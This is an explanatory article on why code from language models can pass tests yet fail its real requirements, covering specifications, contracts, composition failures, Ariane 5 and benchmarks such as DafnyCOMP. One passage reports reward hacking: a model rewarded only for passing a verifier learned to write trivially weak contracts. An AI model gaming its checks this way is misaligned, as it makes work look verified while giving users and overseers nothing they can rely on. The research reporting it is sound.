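# Why code written by a language model can be correct in itself and wrong in its system

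## What "correct" means for code, from compiling to meeting a need

A language model is a program that produces text after being trained on a very large amount of text. Source code is text, so a developer can describe a job in plain English and the model can write a function or a whole application. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a programming task. It usually works in a repository, which is the full set of files in a software project, including its configuration and tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected.

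Code from a language model can compile, pass its tests and still give wrong answers to the people who rely on it. Whether it is correct depends on the standard used, and there are at least five, from the grammar of the programming language to the need that led someone to request the software.

Suppose the manager of a shop in New York wants to see total sales per day. The shop's database keeps the time of every order in UTC, the international reference time, which is the same everywhere and ignores summer time. A model might well write this Python function:

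```python
def sales_per_day(orders: list[Order]):
    totals: dict[date, int] = {}
    for order in orders:
        day = order.created_at.date()
        totals[day] = totals.get(day, 0) + order.cents
    return totals
```

Here `created_at` is the stored time of the order, and `.date()` extracts the calendar date from it. New York is four hours behind UTC in summer time, which has already begun by the end of March. When a customer orders at 21:30 on 31 March, the database records 01:30 on 1 April, so the function adds the sale to the wrong day, month and quarter. Every order placed between 20:00 and midnight in summer time, or between 19:00 and midnight in winter, is counted a day late. The grand total is still right, so a bookkeeper who compares it with the bank statement won't find the error.

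The function comes with a test:

```python
def test_sales_per_day():
    a = Order(datetime(2026, 3, 31, 16, 0, tzinfo=UTC), cents=2000)
    b = Order(datetime(2026, 4, 1, 1, 30, tzinfo=UTC), cents=500)
    assert sales_per_day([a, b]) == {date(2026, 3, 31): 2000,
                                     date(2026, 4, 1): 500}
```

The test passes even though order `b` is the sale that the function gets wrong. Whoever wrote the test made the same mistake as whoever wrote the function. They took the date in the database for the date in the shop, and so wrote down the wrong answer as the expected one.

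### Five things to compare code with

At the lowest level, code is correct if it parses. A parser checks that the code follows the language's grammar, for example that every bracket closes and every loop has a body. If the model had written `order.cent` instead of `order.cents`, the parser would have accepted it, because the grammar does not cover which fields an order has.

Next, the code compiles or, in a language like Python, passes a type checker. These tools check it against the language's rules and the program's declarations. The first line of the function declares that `orders` is a list of `Order` records, so a type checker that knows the fields of an `Order` would catch the misspelt one. It would not catch a minus sign in place of the plus, because subtracting one whole number from another is legal. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* explains that a compiler preserves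 the meaning of what the programmer wrote while changing its form, and does not try to prove the program correct. The author, an engineer at that security company, asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three returned `n + 1`, with matching types. But a Python integer can grow without limit, whereas going past the largest signed integer in C is undefined behaviour, so the number might wrap round or the program might crash. The difference will never matter to most callers, but it matters if another part of the program relies on the wrapping, and the types don't show whether one does.

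Tests compare the code's results with expected answers for particular inputs, and they catch many errors that a compiler lets through. Trail of Bits also describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool that looks for copied code. The model Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the tool stopped producing output and the unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of file names that differed only in capital letters, on a Mac file system that treats them as one name. Tests miss problems their author did not think to check for. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls code with such problems "working-but-wrong" and gives the example of a login system that stores passwords with MD5, an old and weak way of scrambling them. The system still accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so every functional test passes, but anyone who steals the database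 can recover the passwords much more easily.

Parsing, type checking and a piece of code's own tests assess only that code. Code that passes all three has local correctness, as the daily-sales function does.

A written specification sets a higher standard. It describes what the software itself must do, and a line such as "hash passwords with bcrypt" would expose the MD5 bug. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) points out that if the specification is precise enough, and one knows all the properties of the program and its computer, the comparison is entirely objective and a machine could conceivably carry it out. But comparing a program with its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself. Suppose the shop's specification reads "for each date, add up the orders whose `created_at` has that date". One could prove that the function meets it for every possible input.

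The last comparison is with the requirement, which is what people need to be true in the world once the software is running. Code has system correctness if it meets the requirement together with the rest of the system and its users. The daily-sales function fails at this level, but watching a running system can also miss faults, because it covers only the conditions that have come up so far. If the shop closes at 18:00, the function gives the right figures every day until the owner starts taking online orders in the evening. Easterbrook gives a similar example of a door that opens with a password. It may keep strangers out of an office but fail entirely in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

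Code is also only part of what runs. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows machines failed. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) summarizes the company's first analysis as saying that it had validated its last code release in February, that the code had been fine for months, and that it had released only data that night.

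### How a specification connects to a requirement

The gap between the last two levels has a standard account, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They divide the matter into the machine, meaning the computer with its new software, and the environment, the part of the real world that the project concerns. Requirements are about the environment alone; in Zave's own summary of the paper, it is "the only thing". Three sets of statements then have to stand in one relation:

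K, S ⊢ R

- R is the requirement. It states how people would like the environment to be because of the machine.
- K is domain knowledge: facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.
- S is the specification. Like R it states a wish, but it mentions only things that the machine can sense or control, so that a programmer can build from it without knowing anything more about the world.
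- The sign ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who grants K and S can deduce R from them, with no further facts.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The requirement is that the car should come to the floor where a passenger pressed the button. The machine can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor, so meeting the requirement depends on two facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification, S, tells the machine to cut the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip on the step, even though the software still does exactly what S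 requires.

Zave and Jackson also require that K and S not contradict each other. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so an inconsistent specification would "satisfy" any requirement on paper. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) quotes them as requiring the specification to be "internally consistent and consistent with the environment".

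For the shop, let stored(o) be the date in the database for an order o, and shop(o) the date in New York when the customer placed it. Then:

- R: for every day d, the report shows the sum of all orders with shop(o) = d.
- S: for every day d, the report shows the sum of all orders with stored(o) = d.
- K: for every order, stored(o) = shop(o).

If K holds, we can replace stored(o) with shop(o) in S to get R. This deduction is valid, but K is false for the order at 21:30, so the deduction doesn't guarantee R. With the true facts about UTC in place of K, R no longer follows from S, and a function that meets S reports too little for 31 March and too much for 1 April.

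The obvious fix is to change S so that the function converts each timestamp to New York time before it takes the date. For a shop that shuts at 18:00, the function needs no change, because K happens to be true there. And if the owner's accountants close their books at midnight UTC, then R was wrong and the original function is correct.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach the relation to students at the University of Waterloo with a traffic light. Lights that never show green in both directions guarantee that cars won't collide only if drivers also obey the lights and brakes work. According to their paper *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), when the proof fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or its designers assume too little about the environment. Designers can always complete the proof by assuming more,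 even if the new assumption is false. One such assumption is that the date in the database is the date in the shop.

Engineers can write their assumptions down and still get them wrong. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the motor speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the motor speed, and the brake comes off when nobody has pressed the accelerator. van Lamsweerde suggests that the same kind of error may lie behind a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic may have assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, but the wheels of a moving aircraft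 may not turn on a film of water.

Easterbrook divides the checks that the relation requires into four questions. Does the program satisfy the specification? Does the specification, given the stated facts, satisfy the requirement? Have the engineers found all the relevant requirements? Have they found all the relevant facts about the world? Testing a function against its specification addresses only the first. The daily-sales function satisfies its specification but fails because the engineers missed a relevant fact about the world.

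K also need not be written down. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) treats R as the problem and K and S together as the solution. On that view, whoever decides what the software will do also decides what the world must be like for it to work, even if they write down only the code.

### From the language of the world to the language of the machine

R and S differ in vocabulary as well as content, so somebody has to translate. Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers it particularly challenging to show that the translation is faithful, because people describe their needs badly in ordinary language and the translator has to understand both the world and the machine. Her example comes from a 1986 paper by Nancy Leveson. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by letting in a catalyst, and was programmed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were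 if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

So the error is much older than language models. Shaw objects to a way of working that leaves out the step where someone might notice it. In vibe coding, as *Vibe Coding* (2026) defines it, a person builds an application by telling a language model what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. Wu quotes Shaw's remark that this takes no account of the change "from the language of the world to the language of the machine". The older practice of moving from requirements to design to code gave people several chances to find an ambiguity and resolve it. A model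 that goes straight from request to code still has to resolve the ambiguity, but does so without pointing it out to the user.

A developer can ask the model to write a specification first. Shaw points out that the specification must itself be a faithful translation of the need, so the mistake can occur there instead, but a person who knows the shop can read a written specification and correct it. In the manager's request, "day" means the hours from one midnight to the next in New York, while the function uses whatever `.date()` returns. A specification with the words "a day, by UTC" would have given the manager a fair chance to object.

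## Why correct parts can make an incorrect system

Programmers can also write a specification for a single function, which they call a contract. Its precondition is what must be true before the function runs, and its postcondition is what the function then guarantees. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

If the precondition P holds when the code C starts, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes.

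*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each function meets its contract. The function adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. Its precondition is n ≥ 0, and its postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, a loop adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10, which agrees with the formula. For n = −3, the loop never runs, so the function returns 0, while the formula gives 3. The function is still correct, because its contract covers only calls that meet the precondition. The daily-sales function also required stored dates to match the shop's dates, but nobody had written that precondition down.

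Contracts make it possible to check a large program one function at a time. As *VERDICT* (2026) explains, a function's contract stands in for its code, so anyone checking a caller can read the contract and ignore the code. This saves a great deal of work, but any fact missing from the contract is also missing from every check that relies on it.

### A chain in which nobody sorts the list

Suppose that A runs first and B then works on A's result. A programmer has proved both contracts:

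{P₁} A {Q₁} and {P₂} B {Q₂}

To conclude that the pair delivers Q₂ whenever P₁ holds, we must also know that Q₁, the first function's postcondition, implies P₂, the second's precondition. Neither proof shows this, because each covers only one function.

Take a program that looks up a customer number in two lines:

```python
numbers = load_customer_numbers()
position = binary_search(numbers, 104)
```

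The loader's postcondition is that the list contains every customer number exactly once. The search's precondition is that the list is in ascending order, and its postcondition is that it returns the number's position, or "not found" if the number is absent. The search compares the number with the middle entry and discards the half where the number cannot be.

1. The loader returns 104, 101, 103. Every customer is there once, so its postcondition holds.
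2. The search compares 104 with the middle entry, 101. Since 104 is larger, it discards 101 and everything before it, including the 104 it is looking for.
3. It compares 104 with the one remaining entry, 103. Again 104 is larger, nothing remains, and the search returns "not found".

Both functions meet their contracts, but the program gives a wrong answer about a customer who exists. A type checker finds no error, because the loader returns a list of whole numbers and the search accepts one. The tests also pass if the loader's tests check for missing customers and the search's tests use sorted lists, as the search's contract requires.

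To fix this, the loader could sort its list, the calling code could sort the list before searching it, or the search could check the entries one by one, which works in any order. None of these fixes is logically preferable, and each author can reasonably suppose that somebody else has dealt with the order. The program may even work for years if the database happens to return the numbers in ascending order, then start failing after a change to the database that touches neither function.

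### Two withdrawals at once

Parts can also fail by interfering with each other while they run. This function pays money out of an account:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    balance = read_balance(account)
    if balance >= amount:
        pay_out(amount)
        write_balance(account, balance - amount)
```

The withdrawal function is correct on its own because it either refuses a request and changes nothing, or pays the amount and lowers the balance by the same amount, never below zero. Now two requests for 80 arrive at the same time at an account that holds 100.

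| Step | First request | Second request | Balance on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | checks that 100 covers 80 | | 100 |
| 4 | | checks that 100 covers 80 | 100 |
| 5 | pays out 80, writes 20 | | 20 |
| 6 | | pays out 80, writes 20 | 20 |

The bank has paid out 160 from an account that held 100, and the recorded balance is 20. An automatic check for negative balances would find nothing wrong. The broken invariant is that the money paid out plus the balance must equal the money paid in. Here, 160 plus 20 is 180, but the customer paid in 100.

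Programmers call this a race condition. The proof that `withdraw` is correct depends on nothing else changing the balance between its first line and its last, and a test that makes one withdrawal at a time always meets that condition. The usual fix is to have the database check the balance and subtract the amount in one indivisible step, so that it refuses the second request because the balance is already down to 20.

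A contract can include a frame condition, a clause that limits what the code may change. In an example from *VERDICT*, a function that swaps two entries of an array has a frame condition that allows it to change only those two entries. A frame condition would not protect the account balance, because both requests have to change it, but it would at least help a careful reader see where to look.

### Ariane 5

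The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the failure to the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One instruction converted the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

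The conversion therefore worked only if the horizontal bias fitted into 16 bits. Ariane 4's flight path kept the number small enough, but Ariane 5 has a considerably higher horizontal speed early in its flight. About 37 seconds after the launch sequence started, the number no longer fitted.

The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup could not take over because it ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The failed unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system fired. The calculation that caused the failure had no use after lift-off. It was still running during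 the flight because Ariane 4 had once needed it for restarting an interrupted countdown, and the engineers had seen no reason to change software that worked.

The developers had examined this conversion. Their analysis found seven variables that could cause this type of error. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin made those safe. The Board found no justification for this decision in the source code. Nobody had meant to hide the assumption, which the partners had agreed on, but the project had so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

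The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The supplier built the unit to that specification and tested it rigorously, but never under the conditions of an Ariane 5 flight. Later simulations of the whole system used software stand-ins for the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by its own tests or by its service on Ariane 4. It thought every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of the limits created by how it was built, which amounts to a written precondition.

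### Four good packages that would not fit together

The precondition that failed on Ariane 5 concerned a single number, but parts can also be built on conflicting assumptions about how the whole program should run. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes such conflicts in Aesop, a system that generates tools for software designers. The team wanted to assemble most of Aesop from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two packages for communication between programs. All four were written in C or C++, came with source code and had been used in several other projects. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. The first working version took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was slow. The first attempt to save a diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes.

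Three of the packages contained an event loop, the code that waits for the next click or message and runs the code that handles it. Each loop was written to control the program, and the three were incompatible. The team had to figure out how one loop worked and modify it to check for another's messages. They never found time to adapt the third.

The database caused a different conflict. It was designed on the assumption that any two tools using the data at the same time were competing for it, so it blocked one until the other had finished. In Aesop, a tool could hand part of its job to a second tool and wait for the result. If the second tool needed data that the first had locked, each would wait for the other forever. The team eventually wrote its own system for sharing the data.

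Garlan and colleagues note that the packages' creators were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious". The researchers attribute almost all their problems to undocumented assumptions about the surrounding system that were built into the packages. They observe that good documentation for a data type may list the preconditions of its functions, but programmers had no comparable convention for recording which part is designed to run the event loop. In a follow-up article, *Why Reuse is Still So Hard*, they judged that the problem remained important even though software systems had changed dramatically.

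### Testing language models on contracts that must fit

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write contracts that connect several functions. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 300 Dafny programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which the output of one is the input of the next.

The researchers took solutions to programming puzzles, kept functions with at least ten lines and fairly complicated branching, and chained them together in Python. They threw out chains whose types did not match or whose results failed the unit tests. Claude 4 Sonnet translated the remaining 1,200 programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections, and 564 of them passed the verifier. The researchers kept 300 of these and deleted only the contracts. The model under test had to write new contracts that would let the verifier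 accept the whole program.

So the code was correct before the test began, and a low score means a model failed to state what the functions need from one another. One program contained `digitSum`, which adds up the digits of a number. Its result is passed to a function that requires a non-negative number. A sum of digits is never negative, but if the contract of `digitSum` omits the line `ensures result >= 0`, the verifier cannot use that fact, and the proof of the whole program fails.

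The ICLR conference version (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 100 programs with branching calls and reported lower scores for the chains. In *Re:Form*, which shares several authors with DafnyCOMP, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used 300 DafnyCOMP programs to test models they had trained for the task. One was a small model with 14 billion parameters, trained first on examples of Dafny and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts.

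| Test | Model | Programs verified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, single functions | best earlier result | 67.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| DafnyCOMP, 2025 version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of 13, eight attempts | 7% | Xu and colleagues |
| DafnyCOMP chains, 2026 version | strongest model, eight attempts | 2% | Xu and colleagues |
| DafnyCOMP | Claude, one attempt | 2.7% | Yan and colleagues |
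| DafnyCOMP | 14-billion model, examples only, one attempt | 8.3% | Yan and colleagues |
| DafnyCOMP | same model after reinforcement learning, one attempt | 14.0% | Yan and colleagues |

The 2025 version also gives an average of 3.69% across the models after eight attempts, but the 13 scores it lists average about 1.3%.

Composition probably explains part of the drop from 67.8% to single digits, but the two tests also differ in other ways. DafnyBench leaves the contracts in place and removes only the hints that help the verifier inside a function, whereas DafnyCOMP removes the contracts. DafnyCOMP's programs also need far more annotation. Yan and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they also asked for contracts, but on programs of only one or two functions. GPT-4o still wrote almost none that the verifier accepted, although it did well on DafnyBench, so writing contracts was hard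 for that model even without a long chain of functions. They also suspect that GPT-4o may have seen DafnyBench in its training data.

The causes of failure point the same way. Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failed attempts from three families of models:

- In 39.2%, the contracts were too fragile for composition: one function's contract left out or misstated something that another function needed, as with `digitSum`.
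- In 21.7%, the code and its annotations contradicted each other. One model inserted the claim `assert 0 >= 1` into otherwise reasonable code.
- In 14.1%, the model lost the thread of a proof by induction, for example with a statement about a loop that stopped being true after a few rounds.
- The other 25% included syntax errors and proofs that ran out of time.

Only the first group is plainly about the boundary between functions, so composition as such accounts for roughly two failures in five.

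Xu and colleagues concluded that the models' architecture was the obstacle. In Yan and colleagues' study, however, a small model with the same general architecture scored five times as high as Claude after training on a few thousand examples, which counts against that conclusion. A shortage of training examples more likely explains much of the gap. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files.

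When Yan and colleagues rewarded their model only for passing the verifier, it learned to write contracts so weak that they were trivial to prove. A contract that guarantees almost nothing is always met, but it is useless to the next function in the chain. They corrected this by also rewarding contracts at least as strong as a reference contract, meaning contracts that accept every input the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result.

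The DafnyCOMP scores also come from 2024 and 2025 models that could not use the verifier's error messages to revise their answers. Newer models with that feedback do much better on small programs. Breen and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 68.5% to 92.7% on DafnyBench, and *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.5's from 62.4% to 91.6% on 178 mostly small tasks. Neither team ran DafnyCOMP. I expect current models to score well above 14% on it, but no published score confirms this.

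Work on larger projects suggests that the difficulty now lies in proofs that depend on several parts of the code. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write code and proofs for whole repositories in Lean, another language with machine-checked proofs. The unsolved tasks tend to involve invariants that span several modules, which the agents approach by trying to prove each specification separately. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 500 proofs from real Lean projects and found that models succeed less often when a proof depends, directly or indirectly, on more of the repository.

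Even a complete proof covers only what the contracts specify. Breen and colleagues took 75 easy competition problems for which their system had produced verified programs, translated the programs from Dafny into Python, and ran the competition's original tests. Only 32 passed. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, partly because the translated code is slow and partly because the contracts specified what the program should return but not how long it could take.

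### An old problem with a different author

None of this is unique to language models. People wrote the Ariane software and the packages for Aesop. Xu and colleagues tested no human programmers, so DafnyCOMP cannot show that people would do better. People also find contracts laborious to write. Yan and colleagues cite a project in which two computer scientists spent about 220 hours writing them for 50 entry-level programs. And whether a person or a model wrote the code, the chain is unsafe if Q₁ does not imply P₂.

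Human developers and language models differ in how much information they have about the rest of the system. A developer who has maintained the customer database for three years may remember that it returns its list unsorted, because that caused a fault last spring. The repository may not record this. A language model starts a task with its training, the request and whatever files or notes it can read, so it has that information only if somebody wrote it down.

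The people who wrote the event loops could not have known about Aesop, and the Ariane 4 programmers were not writing for Ariane 5. A model that writes a function without reading the code around it is in much the same position as someone writing a reusable package, even when the function is for one particular system that already exists. But a coding agent can usually open that code, which the package writers could not do, and can read far more of it in an hour than a person can.

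People and models can both fail even when they have the facts they need. The Ariane partners had the new rocket's flight path but agreed to leave it out of the specification. Xin and colleagues found that models did better when given only the parts of a repository that a proof depends on than when given all of it, but even then they left many proofs unfinished.

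## What an implicit assumption is, and what it is not

The daily-sales function and the customer search both relied on conditions that nobody had written down. Programmers call such things implicit assumptions, but the phrase is loose enough to cover almost any mistake. Wu gives a definition that one can apply to a particular line of code. Take a prompt and the code that a model writes in response. A proposition is an implicit assumption if:

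1. the prompt does not state it;
2. the code behaves as if it were true; and
3. at least one other choice would also satisfy the prompt but give meaningfully different code.

"Meaningfully different" means that the two versions behave differently on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out.

The assumption that a day runs from midnight to midnight UTC meets the first part of the definition because the shop's manager asked for total sales per day without saying when a day begins. It meets the second because the function takes the date straight from a UTC time. It meets the third because a function that converted to New York time first would also give total sales per day, but would put late-evening orders under a different date.

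The same six lines contain other assumptions. The function adds up every order it receives, so a cancelled order in the list counts as a sale. It also leaves out days without orders, where another version might show a zero.

Wu's shorter example needs no shop or database. The prompt supplies a list of integers and a target, and asks the model to "find two numbers that add up to the target". GPT-4o answered with a seven-line function, much like this one:

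```python
def two_sum(numbers, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
        seen[n] = i
    return []
```

For the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and the target 12, the function returns `[1, 3]`. Python counts positions from 0, so these are the positions of 5 and 7. Wu finds four implicit assumptions in the solution:

- It returns the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves.
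- It returns the first pair it finds, as if there could be only one.
- If no pair exists, it returns an empty list. It could have returned Python's `None` or raised an error.
- It keeps the numbers it has already seen in a hash map, a table that allows fast lookup. This takes more memory than comparing every pair, but less time.

The hash map meets the definition because it can affect which answer the user gets, as well as how fast the program runs. If only one pair in the list adds up to the target, a program that compares every pair gives the same answer more slowly. If several pairs do, the answers can differ. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the function above finds 2 and 3, because it reaches the 3 before the 4. A program that tries every partner for the first number before moving on to the second finds 1 and 4.

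### Six categories and how far to trust them

Wu's benchmark has 180 short Python tasks. HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of programming exercises, supplied 150 of them, and Wu designed the other 30 to be ambiguous. GPT-4o drafted a list of assumptions for each task. The final lists contain 676 assumptions in total, with two to five per task and a mean of 3.8.

| Category | What the choice concerns | Tasks with at least one | Share of all assumptions |
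|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | what the function accepts and checks | 86% | 30% |
| Error policy | how it reports a failure | 81% | 25% |
| Performance | algorithm, caching, data structures | 76% | 22% |
| Data format | type and structure of the result | 75% | 21% |
| Persistence | where and how it stores data | 4% | 1% |
| Security | passwords, encryption, access | 3% | 1% |

The last two categories, persistence and security, are rare mainly because of where the tasks came from. HumanEval and MBPP contributed no such assumptions, whereas they make up 12% of the assumptions in the tasks that Wu designed. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often they occur in working software.

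Two developers, one of them Wu, independently checked the 111 assumptions that GPT-4o had drafted for those 30 tasks. They agreed on whether an entry was a genuine implicit assumption in 110 cases, and they chose the same category for 88%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.85 for the categories. After discussion, they removed two entries and changed the category of eight. The hardest categories to tell apart were input validation and error policy, because a line that rejects an empty list, for example, both enforces a precondition and determines how the function reports a failure.

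This agreement shows that a second developer can apply the scheme, but not that the scheme is complete, and Wu does not claim that it is. Wu developed the categories from 30 samples with suggestions from GPT-4o, and nobody has checked the labels for the other 150 tasks. The functions average about eleven lines and are not part of a repository.

The mean of 3.8 also includes only the assumptions that GPT-4o named, and the code may contain more. For example, the seven-line function always puts the earlier position first. The prompt does not require that order, so this is a fifth assumption by Wu's definition.

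The daily-sales mistake fits Wu's scheme badly because the scheme has no category for questions about the business, such as what the manager means by "day". A rater could still file it under input validation, as an assumption about the time zone of `created_at`.

The categories vary with the material researchers start from. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines 112 problem reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified, all from real software projects. It sorts the missing information into error messages, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. Only expected behaviour, which includes output format, overlaps much with Wu's list. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of information was missing most often, since its table gives 65% for error information and 33%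 for expected behaviour, while its text swaps the two figures.

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) classify failed tests instead. They separate "unsupported assumptions" from omitted constraints, broken invariants, missed edge cases and wrong tie-breaking. In one of their tasks, a function must suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", but the description doesn't define them. A wrong guess would be an implicit assumption in Wu's sense, whichever label the failed test gets. Their category is therefore narrower than Wu's term, and the two sets of counts aren't comparable.

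### Slips, inventions and choices nobody minds

Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes a failure that involved no assumption. A language model was refactoring a program, which means reorganizing the code without changing what it does. While moving a passage from one file to another, the model changed `break`, which ends a loop, to `continue`, which starts the loop's next round. As a result, the code that should have logged an error looped forever and crashed the system.

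This was a slip, because the original code already determined which word to use and no reading of the request allowed the other. A clarifying question would have been pointless, but comparing the old and new code line by line would have revealed the change.

Models also invent facts, such as a package that does not exist. A complaint about generated code in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) lists "hallucinated library additions" among the errors reviewers now have to catch. These errors differ from implicit assumptions, which could have been right for somebody who sent the same request. The daily-sales function, for example, suits a shop that keeps its books by UTC. Code that imports an imaginary package also depends on something unstated, that the package exists, but anyone can look that up, and the code fails for every user, whatever they wanted.

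The code alone may not show which kind of error occurred, because both would produce the same six lines. If the model assumed the stored times were in New York time, it had a fact wrong that the database description could have corrected. If it assumed UTC days were good enough for the report, it made a choice on the manager's behalf.

Wu's third condition excludes choices that don't change the program's behavior on any input, such as naming a variable `totals` instead of `sums`. It still includes some trivial choices. For example, the daily-sales function lists days in the sequence in which they first appear in the orders. A program that prints the result will show that sequence, so the choice counts as an assumption even if the manager never notices it. Wu's tool for listing assumptions rates importance separately, giving each assumption a severity of low, medium or high.

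An implicit assumption also differs from an implicit requirement, which *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes as one that users expect but never state. Someone who asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still expect calls from emergency contacts to get through. That expectation exists before anyone writes code, whereas an assumption is something the code acts on. The manager's implicit requirement was that days follow New York time, and the function's implicit assumption was that they follow UTC. The report was wrong because the two conflicted.

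### Assumptions behind 17 failed programs

*How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, a paper by Sadia Jahan and Xiaoyin Wang of the University of Texas at San Antonio, examines how often wrong assumptions cause failures. It appeared at ASE 2025, a software engineering conference. For each of the 164 exercises in HumanEval, Jahan and Wang asked a model to name up to three further pieces of information that would help, and to give its current assumption about each. They also had the model write the code, then ran the exercise's tests. The abstract lists the model as GPT-4o, but the description of the method specifies the July 2024 version of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

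Seventeen programs failed. Jahan and Wang sorted the failures into three kinds of error that involve assumptions, plus a remainder.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption that the model had listed | 4 | To sort numbers by the sum of their digits, it planned to ignore minus signs, which the exercise counts. |
| Wrong assumption that it had not listed | 3 | When splitting a string into words, the code allowed an empty word after a final comma or space. |
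| Right assumption, badly implemented | 5 | It planned to follow the usual order of operations, but the code did not multiply before adding. |
| Other coding error | 5 | The exercise asked for the largest suitable position, and the code returned the smallest. |

The paper attributes 12 of the 17 failures (71%) to assumptions that were wrong or badly implemented. Only seven failures (41%) came from a wrong assumption. In the other five, the assumption was right but the code was faulty, which is closer to a slip than to a misunderstanding.

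If the model lists a wrong assumption, the user can correct it before any code exists. But if the assumption is right and the code is wrong, the user will approve the list and still receive a faulty program, so somebody also has to compare the code with the list.

Jahan and Wang call an assumption "implicit" when it is missing from the model's list, whereas Wu calls it implicit when it is missing from the prompt. A model can therefore state an assumption that is still implicit in Wu's sense. The list was also limited to three items, so the model might have named some of the "unnoticed" assumptions in a longer list.

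The paper is also inconsistent about the order of the steps. Its introduction puts the questions and assumptions before the code, but its method section describes the code as written from the original exercises. If the list was not in the model's input when it wrote the code, a mismatch between the list and the code does not show that the model failed to follow its own plan. The categories are more useful than the percentages, which come from 17 failures by an old model on short exercises.

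### Gaps that a model can fill by looking

A gap is a question that the request leaves open but that must be settled to write the code. It is recoverable if the answer is in the repository or other records the model can access, and unrecoverable if only a person can supply it.

Suppose the shop's repository already contains a weekly report that converts each order to New York time before taking the date. A coding agent that reads the report's code can learn that the shop counts days in New York time. But suppose a customer buys a coat in March and returns it in April. The manager's request does not say whether the refund reduces sales for March or for April, and if the shop has never recorded a rule, the agent will not find one by reading.

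An agent that can open the weekly report can recover the missing information, but a chatbot that receives only the manager's sentence cannot. Wu's definition also doesn't specify how much of a repository counts as part of the prompt. If a file of instructions for coding agents requires New York time in all reports, a UTC report breaks a stated rule. But if the only sign is that the weekly report uses New York time, the agent has evidence of what the shop wants rather than an instruction.

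Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks in which annotators removed or obscured essential information and kept the answers where the agent could not read them. The team rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, and checked that models with no way to ask a question passed each task at most 5% of the time.

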